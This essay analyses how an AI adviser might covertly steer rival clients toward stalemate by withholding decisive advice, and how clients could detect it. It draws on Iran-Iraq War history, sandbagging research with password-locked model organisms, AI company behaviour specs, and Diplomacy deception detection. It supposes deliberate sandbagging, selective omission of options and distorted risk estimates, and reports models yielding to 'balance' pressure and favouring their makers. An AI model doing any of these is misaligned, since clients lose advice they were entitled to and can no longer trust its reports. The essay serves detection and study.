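# Detecting AI advice that steers a contest toward stalemate

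## Advisers who gain when neither rival wins

Balancing means giving advice whose quality depends on who is ahead, so that a contest between two rivals stays even. An AI system that advises companies, political parties or armies could do this by withholding decisive help (advice that would make one side's victory much more likely) or by saving its best advice for whichever side is behind. The rivals would find this hard to notice because a balancing adviser still gives good advice some of the time. Governments suspected human advisers of the same conduct long before AI systems existed, and the Iran-Iraq War of 1980 to 1988 left many documents recording such suspicion.

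### American help to Iran and Iraq

In December 1986, Bob Woodward's *CIA Aiding Iraq in Gulf War* revealed in the Washington Post that the CIA had been secretly supplying Iraq with intelligence for nearly two years. The intelligence included data from satellite photographs, and Iraq used it to assess the damage from its bombing raids on Iranian oil terminals and power plants and to plan the next ones. Over the same period, the Reagan administration was secretly selling weapons to Iran, hoping to free American hostages in Lebanon and gain influence in Tehran. One US official told Woodward that the two policies together were "a cynical attempt to engineer a stalemate".

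A senior official confirmed the intelligence-sharing the same day but said Iraq got damage assessments, not satellite photographs. The administration denied that it was "attempting to engineer a stalemate", Johnson (1986) reported for the Baltimore Sun in *Source says U.S. sends data to Iraq*. Officials said they wanted an early end to the war with "no winners or losers". One told Johnson that no country in the world had an interest in seeing either side win, and that the idea had never been to prolong the fighting.

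The officials could fairly distinguish a quick draw from a long stalemate, but the distinction would have been of little use to an Iraqi general. Under either policy, he could expect enough help to keep Iraq in the war but not enough to win it. Another official argued that the arms for Iran were too few to change the outcome, and that any intelligence for Iraq would do little more than offset Iran's "upper hand". Stephen Goose, an analyst at the Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group, thought that Iraq's more precise bombing in recent months had somewhat reduced Iran's slight advantage.

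US officials reasoned in much the same way among themselves. In talking points that the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, has put online, they wrote that they wanted a negotiated end to the war in which neither side dominated, and that victory by either would destabilise the region. Iran was refusing to negotiate, partly because it believed it could win a war of attrition, so they concluded that the United States should bolster Iraq.

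If Washington was balancing, its help should have risen as Iraq's position worsened, and for most of the war it did. Iraq invaded in September 1980 and advanced deep into Iran, but by mid-1982 it was on the defensive. According to *Shaking Hands with Saddam Hussein* (Battle, 2003), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, the United States then decided that an Iranian victory would not serve its interests and began to support Iraq. In April 1984 President Reagan issued a directive that called for plans "to avert an Iraqi collapse". Woodward's sources said that the first intelligence assistance also came that year, when some people feared that Iran might overrun Iraq.

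The United States began giving Iraq much more intelligence late in 1987. Analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency saw in satellite images that Iran had found a gap in the Iraqi lines near Basra, and warned that if the city fell, Iraq's army would collapse and Iran would win the war. Reagan wrote in the margin of their report, "An Iranian victory is unacceptable", and the agency then received permission to give Iraq all the detail it had on Iranian combat units. Rick Francona, a retired Air Force officer who worked at the agency, gave this account in *America helped Saddam Hussein as he gassed Iran, CIA files show* (2013), a Foreign Policy investigation reprinted in The Gazette.

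The same investigation contains the best evidence that the United States was not trying to balance the two sides. It described Reagan's policy as an Iraqi victory, whatever the cost, and American help did not decline when Iraq recovered. American intelligence supported the offensives of early 1988, in which Iraq used nerve gas, as US officials had known it would. *U.S. Secretly Aided Iraq in War With Iran, Book Says* (Los Angeles Times, 1989) reports a similar claim from a book by the journalist Robin Wright, that the Americans played a key role in preparing an assault that forced Iran to accept a cease-fire. A balancer would have reduced its help once Iraq was winning. Rescuing a client and balancing a contest produce the same conduct while the client is losing, so the two can be told apart only when it gets ahead.

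Even the chronology is disputed. Francona remembered the CIA and the State Department blocking a Pentagon plan to share intelligence with Iraq in 1986, but Woodward's sources said satellite data was reaching Baghdad within hours of a raid that year. In the Iran Times article *Foreign Policy magazine says US 'helped Saddam as he gassed Iran'*, Nelson objected that the declassified documents show only help to Iraqi defences. A quarter of a century later, people with access to the files still disagreed about what Washington had been trying to do.

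### The third party who profits

In *The Number of Members as Determining the Sociological Form of the Group*, the German sociologist Georg Simmel (1902) gave the classic account of why an outsider might want a quarrel to continue. A third party may mediate or arbitrate for the good of the whole group, or he may exploit the quarrel for his own gain. Simmel called a third party who exploits the quarrel the *tertius gaudens*, Latin for "the third who rejoices".

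Sometimes a third party gains without doing anything, because the rivals hold each other in check and it can take what one of them would otherwise have contested. The Arab states of the Gulf were in roughly this position, according to *Not-So-Fine Impartiality*, a Los Angeles Times editorial from December 1986. The editorial described them as threatened by both Iran and Iraq, and said they probably would not have minded an indefinite stalemate if they had not been paying Iraq heavy subsidies.

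An adviser is closer to the third party in a more active case, where the rivals compete for his help and he can name his terms. How much strength he needs depends on the gap between them. When they are nearly equal, a very small addition is enough to decide the contest, which is how Simmel explained the influence of minor parties in parliaments. Suppose, for illustration, that good advice multiplies a side's odds of winning by 1.2. It would raise a 50 per cent chance of winning to about 54.5 per cent and a 90 per cent chance to about 91.5, but would add less than 0.2 percentage points to a 99 per cent chance. On these assumptions, an adviser has the most to offer when the lead, meaning how far one side's chance of winning exceeds its rival's, is close to zero.

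Simmel observed that a steady outsider's position also grows stronger the longer the outcome of a struggle stays in doubt. His grandest example was the medieval church among the quarrelling secular powers. The outsider loses this advantage if the rivals unite, and usually if one of them wins, because the winner no longer has to compete for the outsider's support. The outsider, or *tertius gaudens*, therefore has reason to dislike a quick draw almost as much as a quick win. If American officials were truthful about wanting the war over, the description fits them badly.

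An AI adviser might gain from a stalemate through continued use, which brings fees to the company that runs it, or through the access that anxious clients grant, such as private plans or authority to act without asking. Training that rewards a system for being consulted again could leave it with a tendency to give advice that keeps clients in need of more, even if the system isn't scheming to do so. A developer or an intruder could also give the system a preference for stalemate on purpose, and a well-meant rule against helping anyone to dominate might have a similar effect.

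Not every third party who stands to gain from a stalemate will try to keep the rivals evenly matched. An adviser with a reputation for winning attracts new clients, who may be worth more than one long quarrel. Simmel also described an opposite technique, which he classed under *divide et impera* (divide and rule), in which the third party supports the stronger rival until the weaker is finished, then turns on the isolated survivor. A motive for stalemate is therefore a reason to examine the advice, but poor evidence that the advice steers toward one.

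### One client or two

An AI system could steer a contest toward stalemate either as a shared adviser, which serves both rivals, or as a single-client adviser, which serves only one but prefers that neither wins.

The shared adviser can keep a contest level by weakening the advice it gives the leader or improving the advice it gives the side that is behind. It can do this without giving either client a bad answer, as long as the trailing client gets slightly better ones. Two copies of the same system, each advising one faction, could also keep the contest level without a secret channel between them if each adjusted its advice to the position its client described.

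Each faction sees its own questions, the answers and what happened afterwards, but not what the adviser told the other side, and it may not know that the other side is a client. In October 1986 the CIA's director, William Casey, who knew about the American arms sales to Iran, met Iraq's foreign minister to check that he was satisfied with the intelligence the United States was giving Iraq. A Lebanese magazine exposed the dealings with Iran the following month. *Papers From Iraqi Archive Reveal Conspiratorial Mind-Set of Hussein*, an article on History News Network, reports that Saddam Hussein told his aides that it could "only be a conspiracy against Iraq" and inferred that the Americans were trying to prolong the war. The article itself attributes the sales to various other reasons. In a 2012 review of research on captured Iraqi records, the historian Ibrahim Al-Marashi judged that the revelation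 essentially cancelled the goodwill that the American tilt towards Iraq had earned.

Iran had grounds for suspicion too. In January 1987 the New York Times reported that the United States had fed both countries distorted intelligence to stop either from winning. The CIA called the report false, and Secretary of State George Shultz said that as far as he knew the information for Iraq had been "dead on the mark". But Woodward and Morgan (1987), in *Soviet Threat Toward Iran Overstated, Casey Concluded*, quoted a congressional source who said the intelligence given to Iran was generally accurate but knew of one exception, when the Americans overstated Iraq's strength to deter an Iranian attack. If the source was right, Tehran could have checked most of what it received, found it true, and still missed the false report of Iraq's strength.

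Two rivals who share an adviser hold the complete record of its advice between them, but they cannot easily compare their records because each would have to show the other its plans. The adviser cannot easily clear itself of suspicion either. Simmel noticed the same problem with mediators who have ties to both parties. They can seldom prove that their interest in each is equal, and both parties often suspect them.

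An adviser with a single client can steer the contest toward stalemate only by varying the quality of its advice to that client, so it would advise well when the client is losing and less well when the client is close to winning. The rival sees only the client's moves and has no reason to complain. The client has the full record of the advice but doesn't know what advice it should have received.

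Iraq's complaint about Fao shows how little a client can learn about an adviser's intent from its own record alone. Taha Yassin Ramadan, a deputy prime minister, charged in January 1987 that the United States had deliberately supplied misleading intelligence. In the interview reported in Stars and Stripes' *Iraq says U.S. gave misleading data* (1987), he said his government first became suspicious in February 1986, when the Americans insisted that Iran would attack a central point on the border and Iran instead launched a major assault on Fao. An honest mistake would have looked the same to Iraq. Ramadan also thought that Washington wanted Iraq defeated, which goes well beyond balancing the two sides.

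Advice to hold back is just as hard to interpret. An official told Woodward that in 1985 the United States put diplomatic pressure on Iraq not to destroy the Iranian oil terminal at Kharg Island. This could look like an adviser steering its client away from a decisive blow, but Battle's documents show that the United States also wanted to keep oil flowing from the Gulf. By the autumn of 1986, Casey was encouraging Iraq to attack more economic targets.

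### Language models that underperform

Most AI systems that give general advice today are language models. Developers first train these programs on very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, then train them further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Fine-tuning is further training of this kind that uses a comparatively small set of examples to adjust an existing model, and it can introduce new skills or unwanted behavior.

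Sandbagging, a close relative of balancing, is deliberately performing below one's ability. Most studies of it concern models under evaluation, because a model that hid a dangerous skill during a safety test could mislead the people who decide whether to release it. *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* describes an experiment at the AI Security Institute, a British government body. One team trained five models, some to underperform on certain tests and others to serve as decoys, and a second team tried to work out which was which. The first team used password locking, which makes a model perform poorly unless a particular condition holds. Balancing would have the same structure, with the state of the contest as the condition.

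A model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave is called a model organism, after the fruit flies and mice that biologists breed for study. Because the researchers know what fault they built in, they can tell whether a detection method has found it. The second team tried black-box tests, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. These tests had very little success in this experiment, yet they are normally the only kind available to a faction that consults an adviser over the internet. The team also tried white-box methods, which use the activity inside the model, and elicitation, which means prompting or training a model so that it shows its full ability. For elicitation, the team fine-tuned models on worked examples of tasks the models had seemed to do poorly. It expected a sandbagging model to improve more than one that was simply weak.

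Models can underperform selectively when somebody trains them to. The AI Security Institute cautioned that password locking may not resemble sandbagging that arises without such training, and that a genuinely deceptive model would probably have to reason about when to hold back, which might make it easier to catch. The experiment also involved no rivals, and nobody acted on the advice. The worry about AI advisers is based on work like this and on the human precedents, not on any documented case of an AI system balancing real rivals.

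## What counts as steering toward stalemate

To tell whether advice depends on who is ahead, we need to measure both the lead and the quality of the advice. Both measures can be based on each side's chance of winning. Suppose two armies, North and South, consult the same adviser, and assume for simplicity that one of them must eventually win. If both carry on as they are, North has a 0.55 chance of winning and South has 0.45. North's lead, L, is its chance minus South's, which is 0.10, so South's lead is −0.10.

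North can encircle South's main force, which would give it a 0.85 chance of winning, attack frontally (0.70) or hold its line (0.55). The adviser tells it to hold. The shortfall, written S, is the chance of winning under the best available action minus the chance under the recommended one:

S = p(a*) − p(r)

Here p(a) is the recipient's chance of winning if it takes action a, a* is the best action available, and r is the action the adviser recommends. North's shortfall, p(a*) − p(r), is 0.85 − 0.55 = 0.30. South can hold (0.45 chance of winning), fall back to a river (0.44) or counter-attack (0.25). The adviser tells it to fall back, so its shortfall is 0.01. If both armies follow the advice, North's chance of winning is 0.56 and South's is 0.44. If North had encircled instead, its chance would have been 0.85 and South's 0.15.

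Advice counts as decisive help if following it would raise the recipient's chance of winning by a threshold amount, compared with carrying on as before. The client should set this threshold before looking at the advice. With a threshold of 0.20, the encirclement qualifies because it adds 0.30, but the frontal attack adds only 0.15 and does not. South has no decisive option, so the adviser has nothing decisive to withhold from it. North ends up roughly where it would have been if it had never asked, so its generals see no obvious loss.

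The best action must be judged on the information available when the client asked, not in hindsight. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets a similar standard for AI agents that bargain or choose investments for a client while an outsider tries to extract the client's secrets or mislead the agent. It defines the correct decision, d*, as the option with the highest value given the client's constraints, the client's preferences and the evidence the client has authorised. An agent is right only if it picks d*. On that all-or-nothing score, telling North to hold and telling it to attack frontally would be equally wrong, even though the advice to hold has twice the shortfall.

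The lead should be calculated without the option that the adviser may be withholding. Including the encirclement would raise North's lead from 0.10 to 0.70. An adviser too weak to spot encirclements would then seem to give worse advice whenever its client was ahead, because each missed encirclement would raise both the lead and the shortfall.

### Balancing, favouritism and incapacity

A large shortfall can have several causes, and it helps to write them as separate terms of a sum:

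S = a + bL + cN + dD

N is 1 when the advice goes to North and 0 when it goes to South, D is the difficulty of the question, and a is the shortfall that remains when the other terms are zero. Balancing means b is positive, so the shortfall grows with the recipient's lead. Favouritism means c is not zero, so the shortfall depends on who the recipient is. Incapacity means d is positive, so the adviser does worse on harder questions. An adviser can have all of these faults at once. The shortfall does not have to grow in a straight line with the lead. For example, an adviser could give its best help until the recipient's lead reached 0.30 and only then begin to hold back.

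A suspicious client is most likely to check for favouritism, and that check can miss balancing altogether. Suppose each army asks twenty questions during the war, ten while ahead and ten while behind. The adviser gives advice with a shortfall of 0.30 to whichever army is ahead and 0.01 to whichever is behind. North's average shortfall is (10 × 0.30 + 10 × 0.01) / 20 = 0.155, and so is South's. Comparing the two averages would show no favouritism, even though the adviser gave bad advice to whichever army was ahead.

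If one side leads more often than the other, the same conduct looks like favouritism. If North is ahead for fifteen of the twenty questions, its average shortfall rises to about 0.23 while South's drops to about 0.08, and North would reasonably conclude that the adviser favoured South. The difference vanishes once North compares only the answers that the two armies received when they were equally far ahead. But if North leads throughout, it cannot make that comparison, and no one can use the record of advice to tell b from c. American help to Iraq was similarly hard to interpret while Iraq was losing.

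In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) test carefully for favouritism, though they studied how models discuss news, not how they advise rivals. They gave 21 language models from seven AI companies 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 differently worded prompts, and measured whether each company's models were kinder about its own controversies than about the other companies'. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were, but the study found no such evidence for Alibaba, Meta or Google. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means complete partiality to the maker, xAI's models scored 0.15. Finke and Casper argue that ordinary users could not detect an effect of this kind without a fairly large statistical test. Their measure compares how models treat different parties based on who they are, which suits their question, but it would give a score of zero for a balancer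 whose clients took equal turns in the lead.

Incapacity is harder to separate from balancing because the leader's questions may be more difficult. Working out how to finish off a retreating army could take more skill than working out where to dig in. A fair comparison therefore needs questions of similar difficulty, and it must also allow for how much the choice matters in each. An ignorant adviser who picked at random among North's three options would have an average shortfall of 0.15. For South the average would be only 0.07, because South's options are closer in value. The shortfall is about twice as large for North, the leader, even though the adviser doesn't know who is ahead.

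One remedy is to express the shortfall as a share of the gap between the best and worst options. In the example, the adviser's answer to North fell short by the full 0.30 possible, and its answer to South by only 0.01 of a possible 0.20. The difference remains after this correction, but two answers are far too few to establish a pattern. In practice, someone would also have to estimate each of these chances.

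### Advisers that resemble a balancer

The simplest balancer is a chess adviser that always recommends the move that keeps the evaluation closest to even. Chess programs evaluate a position with a number, positive if White is better and negative if Black is. Suppose White can choose moves that leave the evaluation at +5, +2 or +0.3. The adviser recommends +0.3, which gives up most of White's advantage. If Black can then choose between +0.3 and +1.5, the adviser recommends +0.3, which is Black's best move. If Black can later choose between −4 and 0, the adviser recommends 0, which gives Black an even position instead of a large advantage.

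This adviser meets the definition, although it ignores who its clients are and tells them nothing false about the position. Balancing is a pattern in the advice, and whether it wrongs anyone depends on what the client has agreed to. Someone could sell this adviser as a sparring partner that keeps games close, for example, and a player who bought it for that purpose would have no complaint.

An adviser that wants fewer deaths is a harder case. It might tell North to hold because an encirclement would kill thousands. If it would also warn South off an equally bloody attack that promised victory, its shortfalls depend on expected deaths, not on which side is ahead. Such an adviser should sometimes favour a decisive attack, since a quick victory can kill fewer people than years of trench warfare. It becomes a balancer if it concludes that evenly matched armies kill fewer people, or that any winner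 would massacre the loser, and so holds back whichever side is ahead. Its motive may be admirable, but its advice still lowers North's chance of winning by 0.30 to serve an aim that North did not choose.

Caution can produce the same advice as balancing in one contest without producing the same pattern across contests. In many contests, caution suits the side that is ahead, which is content if nothing changes, and hurts the side that is behind, which needs to gamble. A cautious adviser would therefore have larger shortfalls when advising the losing side, the reverse of balancing. The encirclement is an exception because the leader's best option is the bold one. Changing South's position so that its counter-attack offers 0.50 instead of 0.25 would separate the two explanations. A cautious adviser would still tell South to hold, a shortfall of 0.05, while a balancer would tell it to attack.

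An adviser that says nothing false can still cause a shortfall by omitting the best option. Suppose it explains accurately that holding would preserve North's supplies and rest its troops, but never mentions encirclement. The shortfall is 0.30, the same as if it had lied about the encirclement's prospects. If it instead lists the frontal attack and holding with correct odds and lets North choose, the shortfall is still at least 0.15, because the best listed option is worth 0.70 and the best available option is worth 0.85.

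Checking whether an adviser's statements are true is therefore no substitute for checking what it recommends. Huang and colleagues score the two separately. To score evidence, they check each reason an agent gives against its cited source, but not whether the reasons together justify the decision. An adviser that gave North only true, well-sourced reasons for holding could get full marks for evidence and nothing for the decision. With their training weights, its total reward would be −0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1.

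An omission also leaves open whether the adviser knew of the option. Advice that leaves out an encirclement falls equally short whether the adviser withheld that option or never found it, so proving that the adviser held back on purpose requires evidence beyond the shortfall.

### When winning is not the only aim

A general could object that chance of winning is the wrong measure, because factions also care about the losses they suffer in winning and about escalation, such as a desperate enemy using nerve gas or a neighbouring power joining the war. The objection is serious because these dangers often peak when one side is about to win. An honest adviser may then advise restraint just when a balancer would, and a shortfall measured only in chances of winning would count the honest advice as a fault.

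The definition can absorb the objection if the client's overall value for an action replaces its chance of winning:

V(a) = p(a) − kC(a) − eE(a)

C is the expected cost of the action, E is the risk of escalation, and k and e are weights for how much the client minds each. The best action, a*, is now the one with the highest V, and the shortfall is now V(a*) − V(r). Balancing still means the shortfall grows with the recipient's lead. The d* used by Huang and colleagues likewise depends on the client's constraints and preferences as well as on the evidence.

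Suppose North treats every 1,000 deaths as equivalent to losing 0.01 of its chance of winning. Each percentage point of escalation risk counts for 0.02 in the first version of its preferences and 0.01 in the second.

| North's option | Chance of winning | Expected deaths | Risk of escalation | Value if a point of risk counts for 0.02 | Value if it counts for 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encircle | 0.85 | 10,000 | 15% | 0.45 | 0.60 |
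| Attack frontally | 0.70 | 12,000 | 4% | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Hold | 0.55 | 3,000 | 0% | 0.52 | 0.52 |

If North has the stronger fear of escalation, holding is its best option and the shortfall of 0.30 disappears. With half that fear, encirclement is best again and the advice to hold leaves North 0.08 short. The same advice is therefore faultless or poor depending on how much North fears escalation, even though the military position is unchanged.

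The weights have to be the client's own. In the case of the Kharg Island oil terminal, keeping Gulf oil flowing mattered much more to Washington than to Iraq, which was at war with the terminal's owner. An adviser that chooses the weights after giving its advice can excuse almost any advice. The client should write them down beforehand for both good and bad positions, because a faction close to victory may sincerely fear escalation more than one with nothing left to lose. If the client's stated weights change in that way, an adviser serves it well by giving more cautious advice when it is ahead.

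An adviser could also hide a shortfall in its estimates of cost and risk. If it believed the danger of escalation was 5 per cent but reported 15, it could make holding look best on North's own weights. The Americans did something close to this if they overstated Iraq's strength to Iran. Widening the measure makes it fairer to honest advisers but gives a dishonest one more numbers to distort. A client that cannot check those numbers independently may do better to track chances of winning and costs separately.

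### Open refusal and covert withholding

Some advisers might openly decline to help anybody win. This will usually hurt the leader more, since the side that is ahead tends to have the decisive options. The effect on the war may be hard to distinguish from that of balancing, but the two policies are not quite the same. If South found a move that would raise its chance of winning from 0.45 to 0.80, an adviser that refuses to help either side win would decline to plan it, while a balancer would help South at least until the odds were even.

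The greater difference is that a client knows when an adviser has openly refused to help. A general who hears "I will not help you plan this" can ask his staff or another adviser. He also learns that there may be something worth planning, so an adviser steering toward stalemate would do better to tell him that holding is his best option. If an adviser announced that it would help only the side that was behind, it would be balancing the contest openly, and its clients would not need a detection method to know.

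In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the character and conduct it intends for its Claude models. The document allows Claude to decline to help only if it is open about declining. A passage quoted by the blogger Mowshowitz in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* says that Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is not doing so, rather than "deceptively sandbagging" its response. The passage defines this as deliberately giving a lower-quality answer while implying that it is the best Claude can do. If the adviser knew about the encirclement, the advice to North fits this definition exactly. Claude may keep its reasons for declining to itself, but it should act as a "transparent conscientious objector". *Claude's Constitution* also lists not secretly withholding effort among the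 behaviours it calls broadly safe.

OpenAI has approached the matter by focusing on the adviser's aims. Its counterpart to the constitution is the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The October edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) told models to follow instructions except in particular categories that call for a refusal or a safer answer. It also told them not to steer users, directly or indirectly, in pursuit of the model's own agenda, a rule that Finke and Casper quote. Its examples of steering included "concealment of relevant facts" and the selective omission of viewpoints, so an adviser could break the rule without saying anything false.

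The same list included refusing to engage with controversial topics. An adviser that openly declined to help either army because it preferred a stalemate could therefore have broken OpenAI's rule while meeting Anthropic's requirement of transparency. But Anthropic's passage concerns how Claude should decline, and following it doesn't make every reason for declining a good one, so the two companies' positions conflict less than this example suggests.

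OpenAI has since revised the document, adding a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). The current edition followed on 29 October and organises the guidance around five values, the first being faithfulness to human intent, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two editions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

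He quotes a passage from the current edition that applies directly to the adviser whose goal is fewer deaths. In it, OpenAI argues that people lose some of their agency when a model "privately decides" what they want or which future is right for society, because the model's judgment then replaces theirs. The model may raise consequences the user has overlooked and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its guess about the user's eventual decision as a decision already made. On this approach, the adviser may tell North how many people an encirclement would kill, but it may not keep quiet about the encirclement because it has concluded that North ought not to win.

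Another rule is that users should never have to wonder whether they would have had a better answer without personalisation. OpenAI wrote this, according to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a report in the French technology press. In the report's example, a committed Democrat who asks about a Supreme Court decision should still get both sides' arguments. A general who has told his adviser that he is winning has much the same interest in getting as good an answer as if he had not said so.

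Mowshowitz also noticed that OpenAI had changed its list of risks. The older version separated misaligned goals, where the model pursues the wrong aim, from execution errors, where it pursues the right aim badly. The new list combines them as failures originating with the model, but he would have kept them separate. He is surely right in the case of a faction that doubts its AI adviser, because a balancing adviser has misaligned goals and an incapable one makes execution errors. A more capable model might make fewer execution errors, but it would also make a balancer more skilful.

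These rules are not evidence of how the models behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports OpenAI's statement that its current models do not yet fully reflect the October edition. Finke and Casper found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were among those that were more favorable to their makers, even though both companies had already published statements against some form of bias.

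### Even-handed wording

Anthropic also asks Claude to be even-handed on political and social topics by default, so that people across the political spectrum can regard it as fair. That is a standard for describing a dispute. An adviser could describe both causes neutrally and give each army its best plan, in which case every shortfall is zero. It could also praise North's cause, call South's generals criminals, and then tell North to hold.

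Even-handed wording can also be a fault, as when it presents two sides as equivalent although courts or strong evidence have established who was responsible. *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (Kryshtal, 2026) tested nine model configurations from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. Each configuration had 90 short conversations about real conflicts, including those in Ukraine, Myanmar and the Balkans. A judge model scored each conversation from 1 to 10 for conflict insensitivity, which includes this kind of false equivalence, and a score of 7 or more counted as a failure. The best configuration failed in 6 per cent of conversations and the worst in 47 per cent.

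The failures were most common when the user pressed for "balance". In one conversation, a user asked xAI's Grok 4 to revise a summary of the Srebrenica genocide so that it treated whether a genocide took place as an open question, although international courts have confirmed that one did. Grok removed the word "genocide" from the title and presented the legal finding as one perspective among several. Under this sort of pressure, five of the nine configurations failed between 80 and 100 per cent of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4 with extended thinking failed 7 per cent of the time.

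These percentages come from small samples. Kryshtal used 15 basic scenarios and varied each in five ways, so each configuration had only 15 conversations under pressure, and a rate of 87 per cent means 13 failures. Still, GPT-4o-mini's jump from 2 failures in 15 to 15 in 15 is too large to put down to chance. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4, which was also one of the models tested. Its scores agreed well across five runs, which shows consistency more than accuracy, but two peacebuilding practitioners had scored a sample blind to help calibrate the scale.

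The result isn't evidence of balancing, however solid it is. The users in these conversations mostly asked for descriptions and analysis, not for a plan to defeat a rival, so the model had no best action to withhold and there was no lead that could affect its answers. The user's request changed the wording. Kryshtal suggests that models may be drifting toward whatever the user seems to want, a tendency known as sycophancy. A sycophantic adviser would agree with each army, which is different from preferring to keep them evenly matched.

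Kryshtal also argues that the fault lies in what the models learned in training, not in their ability to reason, partly because extra reasoning did not reliably remove it. With extra reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4's failure rate fell from 17 to 8 per cent, but GPT-5.4-mini's rose from 6 to 9. A similar comparison could help in assessing an adviser, since a shortfall that shrinks when the model has more time to think looks more like incapacity than intent. The comparison would hardly settle the matter, because a model that was balancing the contest on purpose could use the extra time to do it better.

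An adviser does withhold help through its wording when it treats its client's options the way Grok treated Srebrenica. If asked for a balanced assessment, it might give encirclement, frontal attack and holding a paragraph each, listing two advantages and two drawbacks for each option without ranking them. If North can then do no better than pick one at random, its average shortfall is 0.15. The adviser may be treating South exactly the same way, and South would lose less only because less depends on its choice.

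## Comparing the advice with other models

North cannot calculate its adviser's shortfall without knowing the best available action, which it probably doesn't know if it needs an adviser. It can partly make up for this by consulting other models. It could put the same question to a peer, an independent model about as strong as the adviser, and see whether the peer finds a better option. It could also ask a reference model, a weaker model that it believes to be honest. A strong adviser should seldom do worse than a weak one, so if the adviser keeps missing better options that the reference model finds, North has reason to investigate.

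### A second adviser of similar strength

Suppose the adviser tells North to hold and a peer model proposes the encirclement. North benefits at once, whatever the adviser's reasons were, because it now has a plan that nobody had mentioned. Even if its staff could not have thought of the plan, they may be able to check whether the roads will carry the troops.

The peer's answer also gives a minimum for the shortfall. If the peer recommends b, the best action a* must be at least as good as b, so

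S ≥ p(b) − p(r)

The encirclement scored 0.85 and holding scored 0.55, so the adviser's recommendation fell at least 0.30 short of the best option. If the peer had found only the frontal attack, North could have established a shortfall of only 0.15. A shortfall of zero would not clear the adviser, since both models could have missed a better option.

The formula uses the true chances, but North has only estimates. Asking many peers and keeping the most promising answer makes this problem worse. Suppose ten peers propose ten different plans, each with a true value of 0.55, the same as holding, and the estimates scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 0.70, so a faultless adviser will seem to have fallen 0.15 short. A fresh estimate of the chosen plan, from someone who took no part in choosing it, removes most of this bias.

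North also cannot tell from a disagreement which model is right. The peer's advice may be reckless, or it may be designed to help South by leading North into a trap. To find out, North needs an independent way to score both plans.

### Scoring proposals in a board game

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players command the European powers and fight over 34 supply centres, and a player who captures 18 wins. On each turn the players negotiate privately in pairs and then reveal their orders simultaneously, so a player can promise to support an ally and attack him instead. Meta's AI agent CICERO plays at a competitive human level, which makes it an unusually good standard for comparing advice about the game. CICERO includes a value function, which estimates the future reward a player can expect if the players make given moves in a given position.

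Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this function in *Should I Trust You?* to look for offers that are too good to be true. Their program translates a message into the moves it proposes, then calculates three quantities. R(x, y) is the recipient's expected reward when the recipient does x and the proposer does y, and P(x, y) is the proposer's expected reward. The recipient can follow the proposal (f) or stick to its own plan (o), and the proposer can keep its promise (k) or betray the recipient (b).

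Bait = R(f, k) − R(o, k)

Switch = R(f, k) − R(f, b)

Edge = P(f, b) − P(o, b)

Bait is what the recipient gains by accepting if the proposer is honest. Switch is what the recipient loses if the proposer breaks its promise, and edge is what a treacherous proposer gains from being believed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Austria asks Italy for support. If Austria keeps its word, Italy expects 14 points by helping and 10 by sticking to its own plan, so the bait is 4. If Austria attacks after Italy has helped, Italy gets 6, so the switch is 8. Austria, planning to attack, expects 9 points with Italy's help and 5 without it, so the edge is 4.

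Wongkamjan and colleagues fed these values and a numerical encoding of the message into a small neural network. They trained it on messages from twelve games that Peskov and colleagues collected in 2020, in which the players had marked their own lies. They tested it on 1,000 other messages, of which 80 were lies. It flagged 20 messages, 19 of them correctly, giving a precision of 0.950. It caught 19 of the 80 lies and missed 61, giving a recall of 0.238.

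Twenty flags are too few to estimate the precision accurately. Precision fell to 0.727 on a larger collection of games from Meta, where human reviewers compared each flagged promise with the orders the sender then gave.

The same study used a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to judge whether messages were deceptive. Given a summary of the board, the message and the orders that CICERO expected the sender to give, the model flagged 45.5 per cent of all messages. It caught more than half of the lies, but its precision was only 0.095, compared with 0.08 for flagging at random, since 8 per cent of the messages were lies. It often flagged a message because it departed from CICERO's predicted orders, although most positions allow several reasonable moves. A faction could easily make the same mistake when comparing an adviser with a peer model. A different plan is weak evidence against the adviser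 unless the faction can also show that the adviser's plan was worth less.

A balancing adviser would differ from a treacherous ally because it commands no army, so it makes no promise that it could break, and because it gives a leader poor advice rather than an offer that is too good. Of the three quantities, bait comes closest to what North needs. In the formula for bait, the recipient's own plan is a move drawn from CICERO's strategy. That move should be near the best available, so bait is roughly the shortfall with its sign reversed. With a value function as good as CICERO's, North could score every piece of advice directly and would not have to look for lies.

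The study is less helpful for detecting omissions. The detector missed 61 lies, 41 of which contained no explicit proposal that the program could extract. Wongkamjan and colleagues classed only 24 of the 842 lies in the twelve games as withholding information.

A program can learn to value positions in Diplomacy because the rules are fixed, every piece is visible and everyone agrees on who has won. It can also replay the same position many times with different moves. Nobody can replay a war to compare the results with and without an encirclement. Armies also hide their strength and invent new weapons, and governments dispute whether they have lost. An election does produce a winner, but a country holds few of them, each with different candidates and voters. The results of a simulator for either contest would depend on assumptions about morale or turnout that the two advisers may already disagree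 about.

Forecasting records are the nearest substitute. Forecasters answer questions about real wars and elections, and events eventually show who was right. But correctly predicting that North would hold the line does not show what would have happened if North had attacked.

### When a second opinion is independent

A faction with no standard for judging the advice may instead count how many models agree with it. If three models all recommend holding a position, holding looks safe. But all three may have missed an encirclement for the same reason, and language models share mistakes often enough to make this a serious worry.

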